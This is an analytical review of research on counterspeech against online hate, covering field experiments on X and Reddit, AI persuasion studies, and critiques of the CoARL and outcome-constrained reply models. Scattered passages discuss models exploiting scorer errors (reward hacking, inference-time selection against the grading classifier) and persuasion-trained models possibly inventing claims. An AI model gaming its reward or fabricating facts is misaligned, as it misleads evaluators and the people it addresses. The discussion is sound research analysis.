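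The evidence about later behaviour is weaker. Over the next four weeks, users in the empathy group posted about 1.3 fewer xenophobic messages each than the control group, a fall of 0.10 standard deviations. The p-value was 0.056 before correction, and Hangartner and colleagues had not planned this analysis. The same users also posted about 92 fewer messages of any kind. The xenophobic share of their posts, which the team had planned to analyse, did not change significantly, so the replies may have led people to post less without making them less hostile.

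*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up that several of the same researchers ran with 2,102 users between November 2021 and January 2022. Three kinds of reply asked users to consider the perspective of the people they had attacked. One of these began, "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter." A fourth kind only expressed disapproval.

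In the control group, 5.1% of users deleted their post, compared with 8.7% for the three perspective replies together (p = 0.003) and 6.6% for disapproval, which was not significantly different from no reply. Neither approach significantly changed the share of xenophobic posts over the next four weeks. This second experiment therefore replicated the deletion result, but the evidence for a lasting change in behaviour remained weak.

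The disapproval replies were also gentle, so this result doesn't show that gentle replies work better than firm ones. One disapproval reply began, "I understand you're angry, but you shouldn't use language like this." When Gennaro and colleagues compared the replies directly, none of the three perspective replies did significantly better than disapproval.

The people who wrote the hateful posts sent 418 answers to the replies. Thirteen were apologies, 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account that had replied, and 225 were neutral. No strategy clearly provoked more attacks than another, and even polite counterspeech drew a lot of abuse.

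### When a model writes the replies

In both of those experiments, people decided the wording in advance. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether replies that a model tailors to each post work better. They ran a field experiment on X (formerly Twitter) in June and July 2024 and analysed 2,664 users. Some users received a stock message, others received a reply written by Meta's open model Llama 3, and a control group received nothing. Both kinds of reply came in two versions, one appealing to empathy and one warning of consequences such as damage to the author's reputation.

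The team then followed the users for two weeks. These are the averages for each group, with toxicity measured by Perspective API and compared with the two weeks before the reply:

| Reply | Authors who deleted the post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Stock empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Model-written empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
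| Stock warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Model-written warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Bär and colleagues found that, after adjusting for users' earlier posts and other characteristics, stock warnings reduced hateful posts by 1.03 per user compared with no reply (p = 0.022). Users who received a model-written warning made 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a stock one (p = 0.032). Model-written empathetic replies also led to higher toxicity than stock empathetic replies, by 2.80 percentage points (p = 0.048).

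"Backfire" is a strong word for this, because the model's replies did not significantly increase hateful posts or toxicity compared with no reply. The only significant harm in that comparison was that model-written empathetic replies made authors 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post (p = 0.035). Stock empathetic replies reduced deletions by almost as much (2.62 points, p = 0.055), so the model probably wasn't the cause.

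The main analysis also contains 18 comparisons: four kinds of reply against no reply, and two pairs of replies against each other, on three outcomes each. Four of the 18 had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to know which. Tailoring does not appear to have helped, and may have made replies worse than a stock message.

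Bär and colleagues suggest that users recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and resented them, but they did not test this. The wording might also matter, since the stock warnings give general advice about posting online, whereas several of the model's replies begin by telling users what is wrong with their post. Some users may have taken that as an accusation. None of the replies was rude, though. The researchers prompted Llama 3 to avoid confrontational language and checked the tone of the replies themselves.

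Empathy increased deletions in the two earlier experiments but reduced them in this one. Bär and colleagues point to changes at X, which they say has become more hostile. Their stock empathy messages were also vaguer than those of Hangartner and colleagues. Lines such as "Together, we can build a kinder world" resemble the bland reply about kindness, which disputes nothing. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because the model's empathetic replies addressed the post and still reduced deletions.

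This disagreement makes some summaries of the field look too confident. *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger, 2025) reviews the evidence for 25 ways of responding. It describes the experiment by Hangartner and colleagues as evidence that empathy is "a uniquely effective tool", but it also describes a Reddit experiment by Bilewicz and colleagues in which a bot automatically answered aggressive comments. All of the bot's messages reduced verbal aggression, so automated replies can evidently work on at least some platforms, but reminders of community norms worked best and empathy had a smaller effect.

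Who replies may matter as much as how the reply is worded. In a Twitter experiment by Munger, which the review also covers, only accounts that appeared to belong to white men with many followers reduced racist slurs. Training a model to write better replies will not give it that kind of standing.

### What bystanders do

Hangartner and colleagues and Bär and colleagues measured only the behaviour of the people who posted the hate speech. Gennaro and colleagues also counted the likes each xenophobic post received from other users over four weeks. Posts without a reply got 1.98 likes on average, posts with a disapproving reply 1.50, and posts with a perspective reply 0.91. Only the perspective replies differed significantly from no reply (0.133 standard deviations fewer likes, p = 0.040), and correcting for multiple tests raised that p-value to 0.080.

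The researchers recorded zero likes for any post its author had deleted, so a reply that only led authors to delete posts could appear to discourage bystanders from liking them. Deletions probably explain little of the drop in likes. If the deleted posts would have been about as popular as the others, the extra deletions would have lowered average likes by about 4%, but average likes fell by 54%. Some onlookers apparently chose not to like the post because of the reply.

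The result is somewhat at odds with the scenario experiments by Zapata and colleagues, in which a single bystander's response did not change how harmful an incident seemed. But onlookers may judge the post no differently and withhold a like only because they don't want to approve publicly of something that has just been criticized.

The pattern was different for shares. Posts were shared 0.28 times on average without a reply, 0.14 times after a perspective reply and 0.10 times after disapproval. None of these differences was significant, but they give no reason to think that disapproval works less well on bystanders, even though it looked weaker on authors. An experiment that tracks only deletions could miss such a difference between authors and bystanders.

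### Changes in belief

Researchers supported by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that opposes antisemitism, measured belief instead of behaviour. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025) reports that they recruited 1,224 US adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Participants described their belief and the evidence for it, then rated their confidence in it.

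One group discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model instructed to debunk it. Another group talked to the same model about working from home. A third only read a statement that experts or others had identified the belief as a dangerous conspiracy. Then everyone rated their confidence again.

The debunking dialogues reduced belief by 16%, according to ADL's 2025 press release *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. They also increased favourability towards Jews by 25% among participants who started with an unfavourable view. About half of the fall in belief remained more than a month later, according to Fox Business' *AI chatbots shown effective against antisemitic conspiracies in new study*.

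The third group is the most informative for counterspeech because its members received condemnation without argument. The dialogue reduced belief more than the control conditions did, which suggests that rebuttal does more than a disapproving label. But the label was not an insult, and the dialogue was longer and more personal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of evidence. The participants had also agreed to take part and were talking in private. Someone who posts hate in public and gets an uninvited reply from a stranger may be much harder to persuade.

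A large study of AI persuasion also suggests that information helps persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a model or a human tried to change a participant's view on a UK policy issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did.

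Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary how harsh the messages were, so their experiments cannot show whether rudeness helps. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and differences in emphasis and hedging did not explain the models' persuasive advantage. This suggests that a persuader can be forceful by supplying more information, without using a more heated style.

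Message length and the number of exchanges limit how far this carries over to counterspeech. The models normally wrote about 294 words per message, far more than a typical reply on social media. When the researchers restricted them to about 55 words and a human writing speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restricted models still moved opinion by almost 10 points, but over about six exchanges, which gave them much more room to argue than a single reply would.

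The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones. A model trained only to persuade might therefore learn to make things up, which would be a serious problem in a reply to hate speech and would not show up in a toxicity score.

Among people the team contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

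### Evidence on harsher replies

Most of the evidence on replies that are actually hostile comes from conversations that researchers observed but did not control. In *Echoes of Discord*, Song, Perez and colleagues (2025) collected 5,723 pairs of hateful Reddit comments and replies opposing them, and checked whether the hateful commenter came back. The commenter did not return in 33% of cases, returned with a comment that was not hateful in 47%, and returned with another hateful comment in 20%.

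Replies contained more aggressive words and exclamations when the hateful commenter later returned with more hate, and more words expressing respect when the commenter returned without it. Positive emotion was more common in replies when the commenter did not return. This fits the view that insults provoke people, and it is based on what commenters did rather than on raters' opinions of how persuasive a reply sounds.

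The study by Song and colleagues doesn't show that the aggression caused the hateful returns. The worst comments probably attract the angriest replies, and their authors might have come back with more abuse whatever anyone wrote. Song and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether an author would return. The best one reached an average F1 of 0.83 with both the hateful comment and the reply, and 0.78 with only the hateful comment. Always guessing that the author would return scored 0.57. Most of what made returns predictable was therefore present before anyone replied, which supports this explanation.

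The sample is also selective. The researchers left out replies that nobody had followed up, to avoid counting conversations that had ended naturally. This removed cases in which a reply ended the exchange, so if harsh replies sometimes silence people, the dataset would understate that effect. The same caution applies to using such predictions as a reward in training.

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, a larger observational study, reached a similar but more mixed conclusion. It analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years, matching similar cases to limit comparisons between unlike conversations. Replies that gave a straightforward opinion without insults were followed by the least hate and toxicity, even if the opinion contained no facts. Sarcasm could also help, especially where organised extremist groups were active.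 Schirch and colleagues, describing this work, add that sarcasm can increase hate in some groups in the short term.

The finding about plain opinions complicates the case for using evidence in replies. Facts appear to drive persuasion in long private conversations, but a reply may not need them to keep a public thread civil. A model could do well at one of these goals and badly at the other.

The review by Schirch and colleagues also describes an experiment that comes closer to testing tone. Journalists answered uncivil comments under news stories either factually and politely or sarcastically. Readers who saw the factual answers found the conversation more productive and were more willing to join in, whereas sarcasm reduced the journalists' credibility and discouraged participation. These effects on bystanders favour civility, but the answers differed in information as well as tone, so readers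 may have been reacting to the missing facts.

### The missing test

None of the field experiments by Hangartner, Gennaro, Bär and their colleagues included an insulting reply. Jia and Schumann included an abusive one, but they studied bystanders' intentions rather than people who had posted hate. To test the effect of contempt directly, researchers would write two versions of the same reply, with the same facts and the same demand, and add contempt to only one. They would send one version or the other at random from similar accounts, then record what the people who had posted hate did and how onlookers responded.

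Such an experiment would have to be large. Gennaro and colleagues found a gap of 2.1 percentage points in deletion rates between perspective replies and disapproval. If the civil and rude versions differed by the same amount, with 8.7% and 6.6% of users deleting their post, a standard power calculation gives about 2,500 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance cutoff. Gennaro and colleagues had 2,102 users across five groups, which helps explain why they could not detect differences between their strategies.

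Testing harsh replies on real users also raises an ethical problem, because researchers would be insulting people who had not agreed to take part and might provoke further abuse of the groups those people had attacked. A simulated discussion with volunteers would avoid much of this and would work reasonably well for studying bystanders. But people who post hate in earnest are unlikely to volunteer, and they might behave differently if they knew researchers were watching.

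## CoARL: reinforcement learning with and without a toxicity reward

The field experiments did not test insults, but researchers can easily make a related comparison with language models by training one with and without a penalty for toxicity and checking whether the version without it produces better arguments. Hengle and colleagues did this in 2024 for CoARL, a counterspeech system built on FLAN-T5, a language model that Google released in 2022. Their table of results does not support their conclusion that some effective replies may use offensive language.

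These models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), for example, describes a counterspeech system built on Qwen3, a newer family of open models. CoARL's ranking against its rivals therefore matters less now than its ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each does.

### Explaining the hate, then answering it

Hateful posts are often short and leave the worst part unsaid. One of the paper's examples is "Always quiet before the headscarves show up", which implies that Muslims are disruptive without naming them. A model that misses the implication can only reply in generalities. Hengle and colleagues therefore used the first phase of training to teach FLAN-T5 to explain hateful statements.

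The CoARL team turned COBRACorpus, a dataset that pairs offensive statements with written explanations, into seven tasks. These include identifying the group a statement attacks, explaining what the statement implies, and describing how members of the group might feel. The team tuned the 11-billion-parameter model on all seven tasks together, using ordinary likelihood tuning with explanations instead of replies as the examples.

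The second phase trains the model to maximize the likelihood of the counterspeech in IntentCONANv2. This dataset has 3,488 hateful messages with four replies each, one for each intent: informing, responding with empathy, questioning and denouncing. The instruction to the model names the intent, so the same message can get a question or a condemnation. The annotators wrote the replies under strict rules against threats, name-calling and swear words, so the model had little rudeness to copy.

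In this phase the team froze the model's weights and trained a small addition to them, known as a low-rank adapter (LoRA). If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted model uses

$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling number. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Hengle and colleagues set $r$ to 16, so for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns they would train about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, which means that the model initially behaves exactly as it did after the first phase. The frozen weights also protect what it learned there.

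### One reward from three classifiers

The third phase is reward tuning with PPO, with a KL penalty for moving away from the second-phase model. Three classifiers score each reply:

- The stance classifier learned from about 400,000 arguments that people or earlier projects had labelled as for or against a topic. It treats the hateful message as the topic.
- The argument quality classifier learned from people's ratings of about 27,000 arguments. The highly rated ones were grammatical, clear and concise, used proper language and took a definite position.
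- The toxicity classifier is a version of Detoxify.

The reward is the mean of the three scores after converting each to a scale from 0 to 1 on which 1 is best. With $S$ for stance, $Q$ for argument quality and $T$ for toxicity, it is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{3}\left[\frac{1-S(x,y)}{2}+Q(y)+\big(1-T(y)\big)\right]$$

The paper's printed formula applies the 1/3 only to the stance term. This looks like a misplaced bracket, because the text describes a mean with a maximum of 1, but a perfect reply would score 2.33 under the printed formula. If the team trained with the printed version, stance counted for less than they intended. Argument quality and toxicity have equal weight in both versions.

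Based on the results table, reinforcement learning raised the reward by an estimated 0.017. On the test messages, CoARL averaged −0.130 for stance, 0.824 for argument quality and 0.067 for toxicity. These averages convert to scores of 0.565, 0.824 and 0.933, with a mean of 0.774. The version without reinforcement learning averaged −0.112, 0.815 and 0.101, which give a mean of 0.757 after conversion.

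CoARL's third phase, reinforcement learning, therefore raised the reward by only about 0.017. Roughly two thirds of that gain came from lower toxicity, and the rest came equally from stance and argument quality.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each reward contributed, Hengle and colleagues trained further versions that each left out one of the three. They also tested a version without the explanation phase. The last column gives the full reward, calculated as above, even for versions not trained on all of it.

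| Version | Stance (lower is better) | Argument quality | Toxicity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoARL | −0.130 | 0.824 | 0.067 | 0.774 |
| No toxicity reward | −0.130 | 0.823 | 0.107 | 0.760 |
| No argument reward | −0.129 | 0.804 | 0.076 | 0.764 |
| No stance reward | −0.107 | 0.815 | 0.071 | 0.766 |
| No reinforcement learning | −0.112 | 0.815 | 0.101 | 0.757 |
| No explanation phase | −0.113 | 0.816 | 0.124 | 0.750 |

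The version of CoARL trained without the toxicity reward scores 0.040 higher on toxicity than the full model, 0.001 lower on argument quality, and the same on stance. The full model therefore Pareto-dominates it. By these scores, the toxicity reward made replies less toxic without weakening their arguments.

In the invented example, penalising toxicity did lower persuasion, because the scorer rated the harsh reply as the most persuasive. CoARL's argument quality classifier probably doesn't rate insults so highly, since it was trained on ratings that favoured proper language. The reference replies were also free of abuse, so the second-phase model may have produced few forceful but rude replies for the reward to reinforce.

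The explanation phase may have reduced toxicity more than the toxicity reward did. The version trained without it had a toxicity of 0.124, the highest in the table, although it is unclear whether that version kept the adapter. FLAN-T5 models that had never trained on counterspeech show a similar effect. When the team prompted them for replies without giving examples, the original model had a toxicity of 0.321 and an argument quality of 0.710. Both scores improved, to 0.263 and 0.730, after the explanation phase, which taught the model what hateful statements mean without rewarding either score.

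Some of the differences in the table are too small to rely on. Hengle and colleagues give no margins of error, but a rough estimate is possible. The test set has 2,960 message-and-intent pairs. If toxicity varies between individual replies with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is only a guess, a difference between two versions would need to exceed about 0.01 to stand out from chance. The 0.040 difference from removing the toxicity reward is well above that threshold, but the 0.009 difference from removing the argument reward is below it. This estimate ignores variation between training runs, and the table appears to show a single run of each version.

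A later, more worrying result comes from Kumar and colleagues, all of whom had worked on CoARL. They compared it with their own system, HiPPrO, and reported a toxicity of 0.258 for CoARL on an extended version of the same dataset, almost four times the 2024 figure. The scorer probably did not cause the change, because the original FLAN-T5, given a few examples, scored almost the same in both papers (0.299 in the earlier one and 0.301 in the later one). Whatever the reason, the change is several times larger than any toxicity difference in the ablation.

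The test is also limited because every model wrote its replies by choosing the most probable token at each step. A model that would reply rudely one time in five under random sampling might never do so in the test. If the argument reward made rude replies more common without making them the most probable, the increase would not appear in these averages.

### Where the text and the table disagree

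The paper's discussion of the ablation describes a different pattern:

| Reward removed | Effect according to the text | Effect according to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Stance and argument quality improve slightly | Stance stays at −0.130; argument quality goes from 0.824 to 0.823 |
| Argument quality | Toxicity falls slightly | Toxicity rises from 0.067 to 0.076 |
| Stance | Argument quality rises | Argument quality falls from 0.824 to 0.815 |

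Hengle and colleagues suggest, based on the first two rows, that high-quality arguments may contain harmful language and that some effective replies may be offensive. But neither effect appears in the table when the baseline is the full model, which is the natural baseline for an experiment that removes one reward.

Both effects do appear in comparison with the version trained without reinforcement learning. Argument quality is 0.823 without the toxicity reward and 0.815 without any reinforcement learning, and stance is also better. Toxicity is 0.076 without the argument reward, compared with 0.101 without any reinforcement learning. Perhaps the researchers compared the wrong rows, but that would not explain the third claim, because argument quality is 0.815 both without the stance reward and without reinforcement learning.

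The comparison with no reinforcement learning shows the combined effect of adding the stance and argument rewards, which raised argument quality by 0.008 and toxicity by 0.006. This is what one would expect if better arguments brought some toxicity with them, and it is the experiment's best evidence for the authors' interpretation. But by the rough calculation above, the increase in toxicity could be due to chance. Adding the toxicity reward as well then lowered toxicity by 0.040 without reducing argument quality, so even if the association is real, one more reward was enough to overcome it.

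Averages also test a claim about *some* replies only indirectly. A more direct test would check whether one model's best-argued replies also have higher toxicity scores, then have someone read the replies that score high on both. The paper doesn't report such a test, but the researchers released their code and dataset, so others could run it without designing a new system.

### The scorers used for training and testing

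CoARL's scores may overstate its improvement. Detoxify supplied the toxicity reward and also measured toxicity in the final test. The rewards for stance and argument quality came from classifiers that the team built to resemble services from Project Debater, IBM's argumentation system, and the team then used those services to test the replies. If a model learns to exploit a scorer's errors, its results on a test with the same scorer can improve even when its replies do not.

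An easy way for a model to lower its toxicity score would be to avoid naming the group under attack or repeating the hateful claim, since classifiers often fail to distinguish mentioning an insult from using it. Replies would then become vaguer as their toxicity score fell. The paper's two measures of how relevant a reply is to the hateful message show little sign of this. Between the version without reinforcement learning and the full model, one fell from 0.231 to 0.226 and the other rose from 0.868 to 0.876.

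The same confusion may have inflated the second-phase model's toxicity score, which is the starting point for reinforcement learning. That model was trained to imitate replies that were supposed to contain no abuse, yet its toxicity averaged 0.101. The results table omits the toxicity score of the reference replies, which would help to show how much of that is measurement error.

In *CSEval* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team later examined how well these scorers match human judgement. Five experts rated 7,926 replies written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three older counterspeech systems, though not by CoARL. They scored qualities including aggressiveness and the coherence of the argument from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated rank correlations between these ratings and automatic scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

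| Automatic score | Expert rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Coherence of the argument | 0.051 |
| Argument quality | Coherence of the argument | 0.136 |
| Toxicity (Detoxify) | Aggressiveness | 0.219 |

These are very low, and they concern the same kinds of scorer that produced CoARL's reward. Experts do not agree perfectly either, but that can't be the main reason, because GPT-4 with a carefully adjusted prompt reached 0.600 for coherence and 0.447 for aggressiveness. (The expert ratings remain in use. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) takes the ones for human-written replies as its standard.)

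The weak correlations limit the evidence both for and against a trade-off. In the ablation, lowering toxicity scores did not reduce argument quality scores. But if those scores barely match expert judgments of good argument, the toxicity reward might still have weakened the arguments in ways the scores don't measure.

### Larger models and human raters

Hengle and colleagues also gave the test messages to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt defined a good reply as relevant, effective and free of rudeness, and the few-shot versions included three examples from the training data. For another comparison, the team fine-tuned DialoGPT, an older and much smaller dialogue model. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which human raters preferred CoARL's reply for its argumentative effectiveness.

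| System | Stance | Argument quality | Toxicity | CoARL's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoARL | −0.130 | 0.824 | 0.067 | |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | −0.045 | 0.914 | 0.043 | 38% |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 0.148 | 0.856 | 0.013 | 46% |
| DialoGPT | −0.118 | 0.811 | 0.106 | 58% |

Both GPT models wrote better-argued and less toxic replies than CoARL. The paper describes CoARL's toxicity as comparable to GPT-4's, but the difference of 0.054 is larger than the entire reduction from reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 also scored higher than CoARL on CoARL's own reward, at 0.798, although it was not trained on that reward.

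Across the 12 systems in the full table (counting each way of prompting a model separately and leaving out the ablations), those with better arguments were usually less toxic, with a correlation of about −0.82 between argument quality and toxicity. This doesn't reveal much about training objectives, because the systems differ in size, data and almost everything else, and a more capable model may be better at both. It does show that a high argument quality score doesn't require a high toxicity score.

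The exception is at the top of the table, where GPT-3.5 has better argument scores than GPT-4 but is slightly more toxic, so neither is better on both measures. This comparison shows little, because they are different models and both toxicity scores are very low.

CoARL beats both GPT models on stance, which Hengle and colleagues present as a sign that it counters hate more effectively. Taken literally, GPT-4's positive score would mean that its replies tended to support the hateful messages. That is hard to believe, given that raters preferred GPT-4's arguments to CoARL's slightly more often than not. The stance classifier was trained on debate topics, and a hateful post is not a typical debate topic. It may also score polite acknowledgement of the other person's concerns as agreement, though the paper doesn't test this. If so, a reward based on the classifier would discourage the kind of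 opening that a careful human might choose.

In the human evaluation, 35 raters from language technology and social science ranked replies to the same message. CoARL did best at following the requested intent, winning 61% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 68% with GPT-3.5. It also did well at making sense without extra context (57% and 60%). It did worst on grammar and fluency (32% and 31%). On relevance to the hateful message, it lost to GPT-4 (39%) but beat GPT-3.5 (55%). The paper does not give the number of replies compared. With 100 comparisons, for example, the 46% against GPT-4 would be indistinguishable from a tie, while the 38% against GPT-3.5 would probably be a real loss.

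The raters' preferences on argumentative effectiveness follow the same order as the argument quality scores. CoARL did worst against GPT-3.5, which had the highest score, and best against DialoGPT, which had the lowest. So the classifier may rank whole systems correctly even though it is poor at ranking individual replies, because many of its errors cancel out when scores are averaged. Three comparisons are weak evidence for this. Even if it can rank systems, reinforcement learning rewards replies one at a time, so it depends on the classifier's poor judgement of individual replies.

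Nobody rated the replies for rudeness, and the published evaluation did not include any of the ablated versions. In the preprint, Hengle and colleagues compared CoARL with a version trained without reinforcement learning, and raters preferred the full system's arguments 81% of the time. The published paper omits this comparison. The two papers also disagree on how often CoARL beat GPT-3.5 on argumentative effectiveness, with 62% of comparisons in the preprint and 38% in the published paper, and the preprint's results for GPT-4 are identical to those for GPT-3.5. Given these problems, the 81% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning made the replies more convincing. Even if the figure is right, it reflects the combined effect of all three rewards, so we can't tell from it what human raters would have thought of CoARL without the toxicity reward.

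## Training for a civil conversation afterwards: the outcome-constrained models

CoARL's reward scored a reply on its stance, argument and tone. A reply can do well on all three and still provoke a hostile exchange. In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024; not the Hong who wrote the ORPO paper) therefore trained models on what is likely to happen after a reply. They set two goals: that the conversation after the reply be civil, and that the person who posted the hate speech return with a comment that isn't hateful.

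### Scoring the thread

The first goal needs a number for how uncivil a thread became. Hong and colleagues took theirs from Yu, Blanco and Hong (2023), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*. For a reply $r$ it is

$$S(r)=\alpha\,U(r)-(1-\alpha)\,C(r),\qquad U(r)=\sum_i\sqrt{u_i},\qquad C(r)=\sum_i\sqrt{c_i}$$

where $u_i$ and $c_i$ are the numbers of uncivil and civil comments that user $i$ posts after the reply. Both papers set $\alpha$ to 0.8, so incivility weighs four times as much as civility. Because of the square roots, ten uncivil comments from ten people count for more than ten from one person.

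If one person posts four uncivil comments after a reply and two others post one civil comment each, then $U$ = √4 = 2, $C$ = 1 + 1 = 2, and the score is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If four different people had posted the uncivil comments, $U$ would be 4 and the score would be 2.8.

Yu and colleagues labelled the highest-scoring quarter of threads "high" incivility, the lowest quarter "low" and the rest "medium". On their Reddit data, low meant −0.20 or less and high meant more than 0.22. A thread with no comments scores 0, which is medium. A thread with a single civil comment scores −0.2, which is low, and one with a single uncivil comment scores 0.8, which is high. On average only 2.36 comments followed a reply, so one person's comment often determines the label.

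The formula describes finished threads well. Yu and colleagues tested it on 194 pairs of threads in which two annotators agreed on which was less civil, and it picked the same thread in 183. But errors by the classifiers that label the comments affect its results. A comment counts as uncivil if any of three classifiers flags it, so a bystander who quotes an insult to condemn it may make a thread look less civil.

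The second goal, which Hong and colleagues call hater reentry, has three possible outcomes: the author returns without hate, stays away, or returns with more hate. They treat the first as the best, and it was also the most common in Song and colleagues' Reddit data.

### Rewarding a predicted outcome

Nobody posts the model's replies during training, so Hong and colleagues rewarded outcomes predicted by two classifiers, one for each goal, trained on old Reddit conversations. In reward tuning for civility, a reply earned 2 points for predicted low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high. For the other goal, it earned 2 points if the classifier predicted that the hateful commenter would return to the conversation without hate, 1 for no return and 0 for a hateful return. The team used PPO with a KL penalty whose weight started at 0.1.

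Both schemes give a reply about one point if nobody responds to it. Yu, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility*, revised the formula and found that 92% of the replies in the medium group had no follow-up. A reply that ends the exchange therefore tends to score lower than one that draws a friendly comment. This makes more sense for encouraging dialogue than for stopping abuse.

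The bigger problem is that the classifiers predict poorly. When the incivility classifier predicted that a civil thread would follow a reply, it was right 32% of the time, though about a quarter of all replies were followed by one. It identified only 27% of those replies. The reentry classifier reached an F1 of 0.61 on non-hateful returns, but always guessing a non-hateful return would have scored 0.66.

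These figures can be used to roughly estimate actual outcomes from predicted ones. Among replies for which the incivility classifier did not predict a civil thread, about 23% led to one anyway. Suppose a training method raised the share of replies with a predicted civil thread from 23% to 86%. If the classifier were as accurate on a model's replies as on human ones, the share that actually led to a civil thread would rise from about 25% to 31%. This estimate also assumes that the wording of a reply causes the outcome, but Yu and colleagues warn that they found only correlations.

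Hong and colleagues defend the classifiers by citing an F1 of 0.66 to 0.75 from the 2023 paper, and say the classifiers reliably identify the better of two replies. But those scores come from a stronger version of the classifier on an easier task. That version separated replies followed by the most uncivil threads from replies followed by the most civil ones, and the test excluded everything in between. It did not compare two replies to the same message.

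### The methods compared

All the methods in the main comparison started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023. The test set was 2,843 pairs from the Reddit part of the benchmark by Qian and colleagues. The simplest method was to prompt the model for counterspeech, with or without naming the desired outcome.

Another method was best-of-$k$ selection, in which the model generates $k$ replies and a classifier selects one, without changing the model. Among the replies predicted to lead to the desired outcome, the classifier selected the one with the highest confidence. If no reply qualified, it selected one at random.

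For likelihood tuning, the team used either existing counterspeech datasets or real Reddit replies that had succeeded. The table gives the share of replies for which the classifiers predicted each outcome.

| Method | Civil thread | Non-hateful return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23% | 18% |
| Civility prompt | 54% | 49% |
| Reentry prompt | 44% | 45% |
| Plain prompt, best of ten for civility | 69% | 36% |
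| Civility prompt, best of ten for civility | 86% | 55% |
| Likelihood tuning on CONAN | 23% | 48% |
| Likelihood tuning on Benchmark-Reddit | 11% | 42% |
| Likelihood tuning on Reddit replies with civil threads | 18% | 35% |
| Reward tuning for civility | 77% | 71% |
| Reward tuning for reentry | 67% | 62% |
| Human replies in Benchmark-Reddit | 27% | 37% |

The plain prompt's result here is a little too low because empty answers count as failures. The model gave an empty answer to 17% of the messages, apparently because it classified them as inappropriate. Without those empty answers, its share of threads predicted to be civil would be about 28%, roughly the same as for the human replies.

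Adding the desired outcome to the prompt more than doubled the share without any training. Llama 2 more likely responded to the instruction by adopting a conciliatory style, which the classifier associates with civil threads, than by predicting how a thread would develop. When Song and colleagues asked the newer Llama 3 to predict the author's reaction, it did little better than always guessing the most common one. GPT-4o also did worse than a small trained classifier in the 2024 paper by Yu and colleagues, with an F1 of 0.42 against 0.51.

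The results for the two goals support this reading. On reentry, the model rewarded for civility did better (71%) than the model rewarded for reentry (62%), and the civility prompt also beat the reentry prompt. If each model had learned something specific to the outcome it was rewarded for, one would expect the opposite.

Best-of-ten selection reached the highest share partly by construction. The team used the same incivility classifier to choose the replies and then to grade them, so the 86% mostly measures how often the model could produce at least one reply that scored well. Reward tuning has the same weakness, as CoARL did. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of selection to an auction in which the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. The more candidates there are, the more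 likely it is that the top one ranks first because of a scoring error. They show that as candidates are added, true quality can rise at first and then fall while the score keeps climbing. Nobody knows whether ten candidates is past that point here, because the team never observed a real outcome.

Selecting from ten replies helped less than it would have if the replies had succeeded independently. If each reply to the plain prompt had an independent 23% chance of success, ten tries would include at least one success for 93% of messages, but the actual figure was 69%. Either the ten replies to a message were much alike, or the prediction depended heavily on the hateful message, which no reply can change.

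### Why imitating successful replies can fail

The result for likelihood tuning on real successes seems odd. These replies really had been followed by civil threads, yet the model that learned from them scored 18%, below the plain prompt. (A table of counts in the appendix gives 592 of 2,843, or 21%, which is still below it.)

A thread may stay civil by luck, because the person who posted the hate speech logged off or because the forum is friendly. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) argues more generally that actions which preceded a success may have had little to do with it. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that how much a model can gain by imitating successes depends on how much its choices affect the chance of success.

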